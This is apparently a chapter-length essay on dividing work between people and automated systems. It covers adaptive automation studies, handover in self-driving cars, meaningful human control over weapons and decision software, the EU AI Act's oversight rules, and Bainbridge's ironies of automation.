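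Inagaki's model allows for false alarms and for pilots who hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. It also assumes that the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. He proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final decision. Well below V1, the pilot should have it. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have it depends on the situation. The aircraft, pilot and computer are the same throughout, and the two ends of this range are only a few seconds apart.

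The message "Engine failure" means stop below V1 and go above it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki's model showed that a pilot who always has authority needs a display that gives the instruction itself, "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could move between pilot and computer. This is strong evidence against a universal rule that people must always decide, though it comes from a decision with two options and a well-defined critical speed, and few decisions are that simple.

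### Stating where a system may work

Makers of automated vehicles specify in advance the conditions in which a system is designed to function, such as particular roads, weather and kinds of traffic. These conditions are called the system's *operational design domain*. Outside the domain, a human driver is responsible, so the division of work between person and machine depends on the circumstances.

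Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a system's operational design domain usually covers only what the system can do. They propose a *moral operational design domain* that also covers where the system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can drive a nail or injure a person, but only the first use is normally acceptable.

One of their examples is software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews, using their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Suppose an applicant has partial facial paralysis. The recording is clear and the software produces a score, so the case lies inside the technical domain. The employer still has good reason to keep the case outside the moral domain and have a person conduct the interview. The same hiring system would then involve people more for this applicant than for other applicants.

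Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to define the domain and keep the system inside it. Their examples for physical limits are geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and flight envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and many can't be measured.

An obvious objection is that nobody can list everything that may happen on a public road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues largely concede this, accepting that the behaviour of these systems in an open environment can't be predicted precisely and that the moral boundaries will stay blurred. They therefore want people to be able to decide when to depart from those boundaries.

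A designer could respond by listing only the permitted conditions and treating all others as outside the system's domain. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every danger, but something must still detect when the system has left the domain. If a road crew paints temporary lane lines beside the old ones, a camera may register clear markings, which is a permitted condition, and the car may follow the wrong pair. A stricter list doesn't help when the sensors can't tell a permitted situation from a forbidden one. Another drawback of a very narrow domain is that the car hands control back more often.

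A system can also stop at its limits and still hand back control in a dangerous way. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the crash of an ATR-72 airliner near Chicago in 1994. The crew could see ice building up on the wings but didn't know that the autopilot was working against a growing tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised crew couldn't recover.

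In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 had likewise masked the effect of a failed engine until it reached its limit. That pilot regained control at 9,500 feet. In both cases the automation hid the change in the environment for as long as it could compensate, so the crew learned how serious the problem was when they had the least time to act. The boundary of an operational design domain should therefore lie far enough short of the machine's limit to give a person time to understand the situation. Testing the machine alone won't show how long that takes.

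### Who may change the division

When conditions change during the work, either a person or the automation has to reassign the tasks. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines *adaptable* automation as automation that a person can activate or set to a different level while it operates. *Adaptive* automation makes such changes automatically. It is narrower than adaptability in general because it concerns who does the work, while general adaptability could include a robot arm reaching further for a tool.

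A person using adaptable automation switches modes when the work feels too hard or too easy, or when they notice a problem. Adaptive automation needs a trigger that a computer can detect, and Inagaki describes three kinds. One is a critical event, such as an incoming missile. The Aegis air defence system has one mode in which an operator must press the fire button and another in which it fires automatically, for attacks that leave no time to press the button. Events are fairly easy to detect, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and barely trouble another.

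A second kind of trigger relies on measurements of the person, such as pupil size, heart rate or performance. It adjusts to the individual, but performance drops only after the person has needed help. The third kind uses a model to predict when the person will be overloaded, so it can act earlier, but only if the model fits that person.

Early laboratory studies, which Inagaki summarises, gave mixed results on whether people should choose when to automate a task. Hancock and colleagues found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to automate another task. But Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people worked less well when the workload could jump unexpectedly, and that tired people, who most needed the help, were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to.

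Later research hasn't settled whether the system or the person should do the switching. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*. Overall performance tended to be better when the system did the switching, while situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person did. The findings on workload conflicted. One study, using self-reports, found it lower under human control, and another, combining self-reports with objective measures, found it lower under automatic control. Saghafian and colleagues also found that researchers use the terms inconsistently, which makes the results harder to compare.

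Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. This supports changing how work is divided between person and system during a task, but doesn't settle which of them should make the change. Adaptable automation, which leaves the change to the person, has been studied about a tenth as often as adaptive automation, according to a review by Gloria Calhoun.

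*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) is an experimental reply to Calhoun's "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation". Its 27 participants assembled gearboxes with a robot. For one group, the robot changed speed automatically as they came closer. A second group set its speed with buttons, and a third worked with it at a fixed speed. Production was fastest, and participants felt most absorbed in the work, when the robot adjusted its speed automatically. The buttons gave people more autonomy but also more to do. With so few participants in three groups, these differences should be treated as tentative.

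People may value being able to switch between types of automation even if they seldom do it. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) let participants switch between automation that supplied information and automation that supported the decision. Participants rarely switched, but having the option could still increase their sense of autonomy, and it didn't harm performance or raise workload.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 US Army aviators handled four simulated flying tasks at once, while an automated controller adjusted their workload to keep it within a comfortable range. In some sessions the controller took over a task without asking. In others it recommended the change and the pilot decided. Pilots who decided for themselves understood the situation much better as tasks changed hands, and they relied on the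 automation more appropriately.

Vogl and colleagues also varied how much the display explained about the automation. Fuller explanations, which they had expected to help, increased workload, probably because the pilots had one more panel to read. The best combination was a sparse display with a voluntary handover. This complicates the assumption that a display can keep the supervisor informed, because reading it adds work.

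The experiment is better evidence about how to hand over a task than about when to do it. Its controller estimated workload from a model of the tasks and could look five seconds ahead because the software already held the scenario, whereas events in a real cockpit aren't scripted. Vogl and colleagues built the controller this way because sensors can't yet turn noisy bodily signals into reliable decisions about what to automate.

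Either the machine or the person supervising it can have the authority to change the level of automation. William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive aiding in the 1970s, pointed out that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. This supports letting the machine decide. The gains in understanding and trust that Vogl and colleagues measured support leaving the decision to the person. Having the machine recommend a change works if the supervisor can answer, but fails if the supervisor is unconscious or has only two seconds to respond.

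Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. This seems the right pattern where designers can define the emergency precisely and a late response is worse than an unnecessary intervention. In ordinary conditions, the person should decide when control switches, because the evidence that automatic switching improves performance is too mixed to justify the loss of understanding.

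Whoever has the authority, designers must also decide what happens when the person's commands conflict with the machine's. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the autopilot's mode for abandoning a landing and then tried to land anyway. The autopilot counteracted his inputs as if they were a disturbance, pushing harder the other way, and the aircraft crashed. Designers can't avoid the choice by constantly switching control between person and machine, either. When researchers switched control of a tracking task every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, the shortest cycles disrupted performance.

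### Handing a car back to its driver

Giving control to a person is harder than taking it away, because a machine can't make the person ready to take over. If an SAE level 3 car travelling at 108 km/h gives its occupant 10 seconds' warning to take over, it covers 300 metres in that time. Meanwhile, the occupant has to stop what they were doing, look at the road, work out what is wrong and take the controls.

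The car can give 10 seconds' warning only of problems it knows about at least 10 seconds ahead, such as the end of a mapped motorway. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second when its sensors first detect a stationary lorry 200 metres away. The lorry is less than seven seconds away, so the car can't give the full warning. But if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 75 metres. The car can handle this emergency by itself, and asking the occupant to take over would only use up distance available for braking.

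A car can sometimes give its occupant more time by slowing down. If it brakes gently from 30 to 15 metres per second over the 10 seconds of warning, it covers 225 metres instead of 300. The remaining 75 metres take another five seconds at the lower speed, so the occupant gets 15 seconds in total. In heavy traffic, though, slowing down or stopping in a live lane endangers the cars behind, so the safest response depends on the environment as well as on the driver.

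None of this helps if the occupant is asleep. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical car whose maker advertises that it can complete whole trips but requires the driver to stay alert throughout. The car sounds a loud alarm when it needs help but doesn't monitor the driver. In terms of the review rule, the designer doesn't know *d* when the alarm sounds. The operational design domain should include the driver's readiness as a condition, checked in the same way as the weather. One of the driving studies that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed supports this caution, suggesting that people who rely on automation in dangerous situations and suddenly realise they must take over may struggle to regain control and become less aware of the situation as they try.

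On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must keep monitoring how it performs on real roads. AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that the regulations exclude systems that only assist a driver, and that an official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM put the date about a month after the vote.

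The handover rules were still being revised in June, when the final edits changed the requirements for fallback (what happens when the system can't continue), according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. China, which helped draft the rules, is preparing mandatory standards for level 3 and level 4 systems, with stronger requirements for training and informing users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Even people trained to recognize the alarm need time to respond, and the car keeps moving while they do.

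The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, wants every country to define the role of the "fallback user" in the same way. It argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving. Countries would still have to decide exactly when it does pass. If that happens when the alarm starts, the occupant is responsible for 300 metres of road that they may not yet have looked at. If it happens only when they take the controls, the manufacturer is responsible for those 300 metres, and has a strong reason to build a car that can cover that distance without help.

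## What human involvement is for

Comparing the cost of a review with the errors it catches treats the reviewer as an error detector, so a machine that never made mistakes would need no reviewer. Many people would still object if such a machine sentenced defendants to prison by itself, because they want a person to answer for the sentence. That reason doesn't weaken as the machine improves. People who agree on every fact about a machine can therefore still disagree about how much a person should be involved, because they want the person there for different purposes.

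Tsamados and colleagues, drawing on work by Boardman and Butcher, distinguish two purposes of human involvement. In *performance control*, a person corrects or replaces a system that malfunctions or becomes unreliable in unexpected circumstances. In *socio-legal control*, a person recognises when a decision needs social or legal judgement that the system lacks, and makes that decision as someone who can be morally accountable for it. An operator can't always serve both purposes at once. If the crew of an air defence battery switch it off to check whether a target is an airliner, they lose its protection against missiles while it is off. Tsamados and colleagues find that proposals for human intervention favour performance, and that socio-legal concerns are hard to define in practice.

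### When the purposes conflict

Suppose software decides 10,000 disability benefit claims and gets 100 (1%) of them wrong. A reviewer as accurate as the one in the earlier example then checks every claim, catching 60% of errors and wrongly overturning 2% of correct decisions. Wrong decisions rise from 100 to 238. If the only purpose of the review is to get decisions right, the agency should remove the reviewer.

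Accountability is a reason to keep a person involved even when the software is accurate. A claimant who is about to lose their income may want to explain circumstances the form didn't ask about. They need to explain them to someone who has the authority to take them into account and must defend the decision if the claimant appeals. Reducing the software's error rate from 1% to 0.1% would not provide this.

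Once the agency separates the two purposes, it can look for a design that serves both reasonably well. Suppose the software refuses 2,000 of the claims and makes errors at the same rate in refusals and approvals. The agency could have a person review only the refusals.

| | Total wrong decisions | Eligible people refused |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 20 |
| Review of every decision | 238 | 166 |
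| Review of refusals only | 128 | 8 |

Reviewing only the refusals still produces more errors than no review, but nearly all are payments to people who didn't qualify. Those payments cost the agency money, but a wrongful refusal may leave a disabled person with none. Reviewing everything is the worst of the three on both counts, even though it involves people the most. These figures are illustrative, and a real agency would have to measure its reviewers' error rates first.

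Purpose also helps explain why one government can hold apparently opposite views. Firlej and Taeihagh compared American policy on weapons and cars. A 2012 Department of Defense directive calls for human judgement over the use of force, while a later Department of Transportation framework, AV 3.0, no longer assumes that a vehicle needs a human driver. The two are consistent if a driver is there mainly to prevent crashes and a commander is there partly to answer for killing. Some American states still require a safety driver, presumably for the same purpose of preventing crashes, but they disagree with the department about whether the evidence shows that a driver is still needed for that.

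### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to define the socio-legal purpose of human involvement is *meaningful human control*. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons. It spread quickly because it appealed to people who disagreed about nearly everything else, but it came without a theory of what makes control meaningful.

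Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave an account of what such control requires. They begin by observing that a person can be in the loop and control very little, for example if the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. To explain what is missing, they use the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Severe agoraphobia shows how the response to reasons can fail. Someone with the condition may see a person in the street who needs help and know that they ought to go out, yet be unable to, because the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the machines through which people act, which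 gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a targeting system that reports no children near a target meets the requirement only if it would have reported children had they been there. A correct report isn't enough, since a system that always reports "no children" will often be right. The system's behaviour must also change when its users' reasons change.

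The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person needn't be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

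Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action or watch a screen. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, knowing whether a person is in, on or out of the loop isn't enough to tell whether people have meaningful control.

### A landmine, an approver and an unwatched machine

An anti-personnel mine is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Anti-personnel mines: the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war* (2025) reports that mines laid decades ago from Cambodia to Croatia still threaten returning refugees, shepherds and children at play. The tracing condition is easy to satisfy, because the officer who orders the mines laid can know exactly what they do and that people will blame whoever laid them. The tracking condition fails, because the mine responds to pressure and explodes under a child just as it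 does under a soldier. It also stays armed after a peace agreement has removed the army's reason for laying it.

However, the verdict changes if the officer wanted to injure anyone who entered the valley, children included. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can have meaningful control of a weapon that is unable to obey the laws of war, if the commander knows this and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. By the same reasoning, the officer has meaningful control of the mines until the officer's aims change. The point of calling this control, though it sounds perverse, is to make the officer fully culpable, and they say explicitly that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. A more serious problem is that their definition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, so the same mine passes if we choose the officer's reasons but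 fails if we choose those of the people who wrote the laws of war. A regulator would have to settle this before applying the test.

The test also shows which improvements would help. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks discusses the PARM, a German anti-tank mine that sits beside a route and fires a warhead into the side of a passing vehicle. It also describes networked mines that an army can deactivate remotely, which makes them easier to clear after a war. Remote deactivation would let a mine respond to the end of the fighting, but it wouldn't help the mine distinguish a tank from a bus. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and a guarded fence around a minefield would work the same way.

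The second test is a person who approves every target a system recommends without understanding how the system chose it. This person is in the loop, and on most scales of automation has more control than someone who only watches. But if they would approve any target, their approval doesn't depend on whether it is a barracks or a school, so it adds nothing to tracking. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats knowledge of the weapon as the first basis of control, and lists several ways a controller can lack it, including poor training and not knowing how the system makes decisions.

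A conscientious approver can be in the same position if nobody supplies the reasons. In 2020 the architect Eyal Weizman lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa. By his account, an official told him that an algorithm had identified a security threat, but didn't know what had triggered it. The official then asked Weizman for details of his past travel that might explain the alert. The official was handling the case but couldn't judge whether the algorithm was right.

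An approver who doesn't understand what they are approving doesn't necessarily break tracing, because a commander or designer may satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers know the weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect the commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack proper training. Between them they have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no single person has both.

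Closing this gap requires a lot from the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. It includes whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with it. This work all happens before the attack, so a count of approvals during the attack would not include it.

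The third test is a driverless metro that has run safely for years with nobody watching the trains. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this can count as meaningful control, because control need not be close in time or space to its effects. An article from the University of York likewise allows human control to become progressively less direct, provided that people have justified confidence in the system. The metro's safety record alone doesn't provide that confidence, because a system can perform well for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and did well on new pictures, but was actually detecting the snow behind most of the wolves.

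A system's accuracy record can be misleading. Suppose 95% of wolf pictures contain snow and 95% of husky pictures don't. A classifier that looks only for snow will be right 95% of the time, but in a place where half the huskies stand in snow, it will call half of them wolves. Testing it on more pictures from the original source would not reveal this problem. Testers have to change the background while keeping the animal the same, or inspect which features the classifier uses.

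The metro can also lose meaningful human control without any change to the trains. If its manufacturer closes and the last engineers who understand the software retire, nobody meets the tracing condition. That conclusion seems right, because nobody would be able to take charge of the next fault. The example also separates the two purposes of human involvement, since the trains still run as well as before.

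### From conditions to designs

An engineer can't tell from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions how responsive a system must be, and the two authors acknowledge that the answer depends on the context and on which norms apply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, whose moral operational design domain sets out where a system ought to be used, tried to make the conditions more practical by proposing four properties. The interview-scoring software from their hiring example can illustrate these properties.

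1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it. The employer specifies which applicants the software shouldn't score.
2. People and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If the software measures "teamwork" by how often somebody smiles, and the manager takes the score to mean experience of working in groups, they don't.
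3. The people involved have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The manager can reject a score, and has the time and information to know when to.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A record shows who set the passing score, and that person knew it would exclude applicants.

The fourth property is stricter than tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a suitable person exists, whereas Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want an investigator to be able to find that person from the records. The latter regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and each as a matter of degree. A designer can therefore use the properties to find faults in a design, but not to prove that the control is meaningful.

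According to Liu and Xu, the philosopher Scott Robbins objects that the phrase "meaningful human control" has many meanings. "Meaningful" might describe the control, or it might restrict which humans count, so that only somebody with medical training could control software that analyzes X-rays. "Human" might refer to the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government. "Control" might apply to the system's outputs, to the data that developers train it on, or to whether anybody uses it at all.

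These readings can give opposite answers about the same system. A hospital might let a radiologist overrule any X-ray result from its software, which gives the operator control over outputs, but give the patient no say in whether the software is used. Robbins's objection counts against any policy that uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying who should control what, but it doesn't refute tracking and tracing, which are one explicit reading among several. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law.

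### Taking the blame

Accountability can be a poor reason for involving people if it is the only one. An organisation that needs somebody to answer for a machine's decisions can simply appoint a person and give them nominal control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's role a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

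One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They then made serious mistakes, and much of the blame fell on them. Tsamados and colleagues cite the same accident, along with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, as cases in which operators could not identify the cause of a failure or work out how to fix it.

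The concept doesn't excuse every operator. Somebody who ignores a clear warning with time to act is responsible in the ordinary way, and a company might find it convenient to call its own careless supervisor a victim of the design. To distinguish the cases, we need to know what the person could have done. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a principle from Flemisch and other engineers that puts this in order:

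responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A law that made a car's occupant responsible as soon as the handover alarm sounded would break this rule if the occupant was not yet ready to drive.

When a person has more responsibility than ability, a designer can increase their ability, perhaps with an earlier alarm, or a lawmaker can reduce their responsibility. Reducing responsibility leaves a gap unless somebody else takes over the share that the person gives up. For machines that learn, it may be harder to find anyone who could have foreseen the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a practical reason to keep responsibility within a person's ability. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the capacity to act otherwise,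 so a court may refuse to convict a commander who had none of these, even if the procedures put that commander in charge.

Socio-legal control therefore also requires the abilities needed for performance control, because a person can't meaningfully be accountable for a machine they could never have corrected. The benefits officer who answers for a refusal must be able to notice if it is wrong. The two purposes can still call for different amounts of involvement.

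### How the law leaves the degree open

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who is eligible for public benefits. The requirement is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

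The article doesn't specify how much of this anyone must do. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets a number only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

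The benefits agency could respond by having an official approve each refusal, or by having one official watch the overall refusal rate and stop the software if the rate jumps. Either could plausibly count as effective oversight, but the second does little for an individual claimant. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects that claimant more directly. It restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone and often entitles the person affected to human intervention.

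Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that academics and policymakers often confuse oversight with control. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time. Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", but by this definition it also requires control, since a stop button works in real time. The distinction matters to the agency because an official who audits last month's refusals may improve next month's decisions but cannot prevent the refusals already made.

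No court has yet had to decide what Article 14 requires in practice. The EU planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The US weapons directive, 3000.09, is vaguer still, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2023 revision kept that phrase. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the government avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon must depend on constant human input. American delegates told a UN meeting that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving the strikes it recommended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use almost the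 same example to argue for meaningful human control. Both sides therefore consider reflexive approval inadequate, but they disagree about whether a rule should require "judgment" or "control".

In practice, people exercise much of the judgement the directive requires during design and testing. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control because it relies on trust in how the system will perform. But the directive also requires direct control: if a weapon can't complete an attack as its operator intended, it must stop or ask for further human input. The 2012 version allowed more autonomy for non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as electronic jamming. The directive therefore gives "appropriate" some meaning, but mostly through procedural requirements, and it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a particular target.

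The best division of work between people and automated systems can change during a single takeoff, so a rule should not fix one degree of human involvement for every system. The flexibility in both texts is therefore reasonable, but they would be stronger if they required evidence that the responsible person can change the outcome. A provider could plant known errors among a system's outputs and record how many the overseer catches. This would test performance control without dictating how many decisions the overseer has to see, but it would not settle which decisions need a person for other reasons.

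People can agree on the purpose of human involvement and still disagree about how much is needed. This happened in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the treaty's members, who decide by consensus, endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. That didn't lead them to agree on how much human involvement to require. Scholars are divided in the same way. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. All three want commanders to remain responsible, but they disagree about what a commander can foresee at launch,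 which depends on the weapon, the battlefield and how long the weapon operates alone.

In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Draft text the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' preferred term, "control", and makes the amount of each depend on the context.

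## Whether people can do the supervising they are assigned

A rule that calls for human judgement and control works only if somebody can exercise them. Supervisory control also assumes that the person watching a machine will keep enough skill and understanding to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation erodes these abilities. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

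### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do either.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice. This also makes faults harder to diagnose, because the operator can't tell whether a swing in a reading comes from the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment. Operators usually take over when something has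 already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

Supervising an automated plant requires knowing how it behaves, which people learn by operating it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were being monitored by people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience. If so, a plant's early safety record is a poor guide to its future, because the plant could become less safe as its experienced staff retire, even if the equipment never changes.

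Finally, the operator has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

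Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be impossible in principle. If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people, a person can't check each decision as it happens. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement the company considered inadequate. The argument is convincing when a decision's quality shows only much later, but less so when bad results are obvious. For example, an operator who couldn't calculate the best mixture of chemicals can still see that a tank is overflowing.

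### Out of the loop

Endsley turned these observations into a general prediction, the *automation conundrum*. The more of a task a system automates, and the more reliably it works, the less likely its supervisor is to know what matters and be able to take over. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) applies this prediction to AI as well as to older automation.

Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The name is confusing because the problem usually affects people who are officially on the loop. Endsley attributes it to poor displays, lapses of attention and a loss of mental engagement. The National Academies add that automation often exists to free people for other tasks, so it encourages them to look away.

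Rare failures also give people little practice. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will see a failure about every five and a half years. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the interval rises to about 56 years, which is longer than a career.

Reliable automation isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. The table uses invented figures for a plant whose operators catch fewer failures once failures become rarer.

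| System | Failures per million hours | Share that operators catch | Failures that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Twice as reliable | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The modest improvement makes the plant slightly less safe, while the large one makes it much safer even though the operators become nearly useless. A safety engineer who assumed that operators would still catch 60% of failures would expect 20 harmful failures after the modest improvement and 4 after the large one. The conundrum is therefore a reason not to count on the supervisor as a safeguard, but it is no reason to avoid reliable machines.

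Accident records show that the problem occurs outside laboratories. Endsley cites Gawron's count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation or interact with it correctly. The count doesn't measure how often pilots lose track of what the automation is doing, because it omits flights on which they recovered or the automation prevented an accident. The evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

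### Not knowing what you have missed

A supervisor can compensate for an imperfect machine by watching more closely when it is likely to struggle, which requires noticing when they have lost track of the situation. Endsley's third irony of AI is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating, because it reduces their awareness while they remain poor judges of how much they are missing.

Endsley's main evidence is her 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, which compared objective measures of situation awareness with people's ratings of their own. An objective measure might test whether a pilot knows the aircraft's current altitude, while a subjective one asks how well the pilot feels they understand the situation. She reports a very poor correlation between the two. One reason is that people can't allow for information they don't know they're missing.

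She also cites a 2023 study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% of drivers believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness. Yet 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% reported letting their minds wander or driving while tired. Endsley sees a conflict between the first figure and the others. But the percentages don't show that the same drivers gave both answers, and the study relied on self-reports, so it can't establish that the 46% were wrong. Endsley allows that they may have been partly right. A driver who no longer has to steer can look around more, so awareness may be better at some moments and worse at others. An average over a whole journey would hide the moments when it was worse.

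This matters more if situation awareness affects performance. The National Academies cite another meta-analysis by Endsley, which found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This is substantial support, but a count of positive studies doesn't show how many others found no relationship.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens's model predicts a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. He called it the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

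The main quantitative test is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51 across 16 experiments. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance was −0.34. More automation also tended to go with lower workload and poorer situation awareness. Awareness fell in five experiments, showed no trend in four and rose in two.

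These correlations measure how consistently outcomes rise or fall with automation, not by how much. A value of −1 could mean that people took half a second longer to recover or ten minutes longer. A designer choosing between two systems needs to know how large the effect is, and can't learn that from the meta-analysis.

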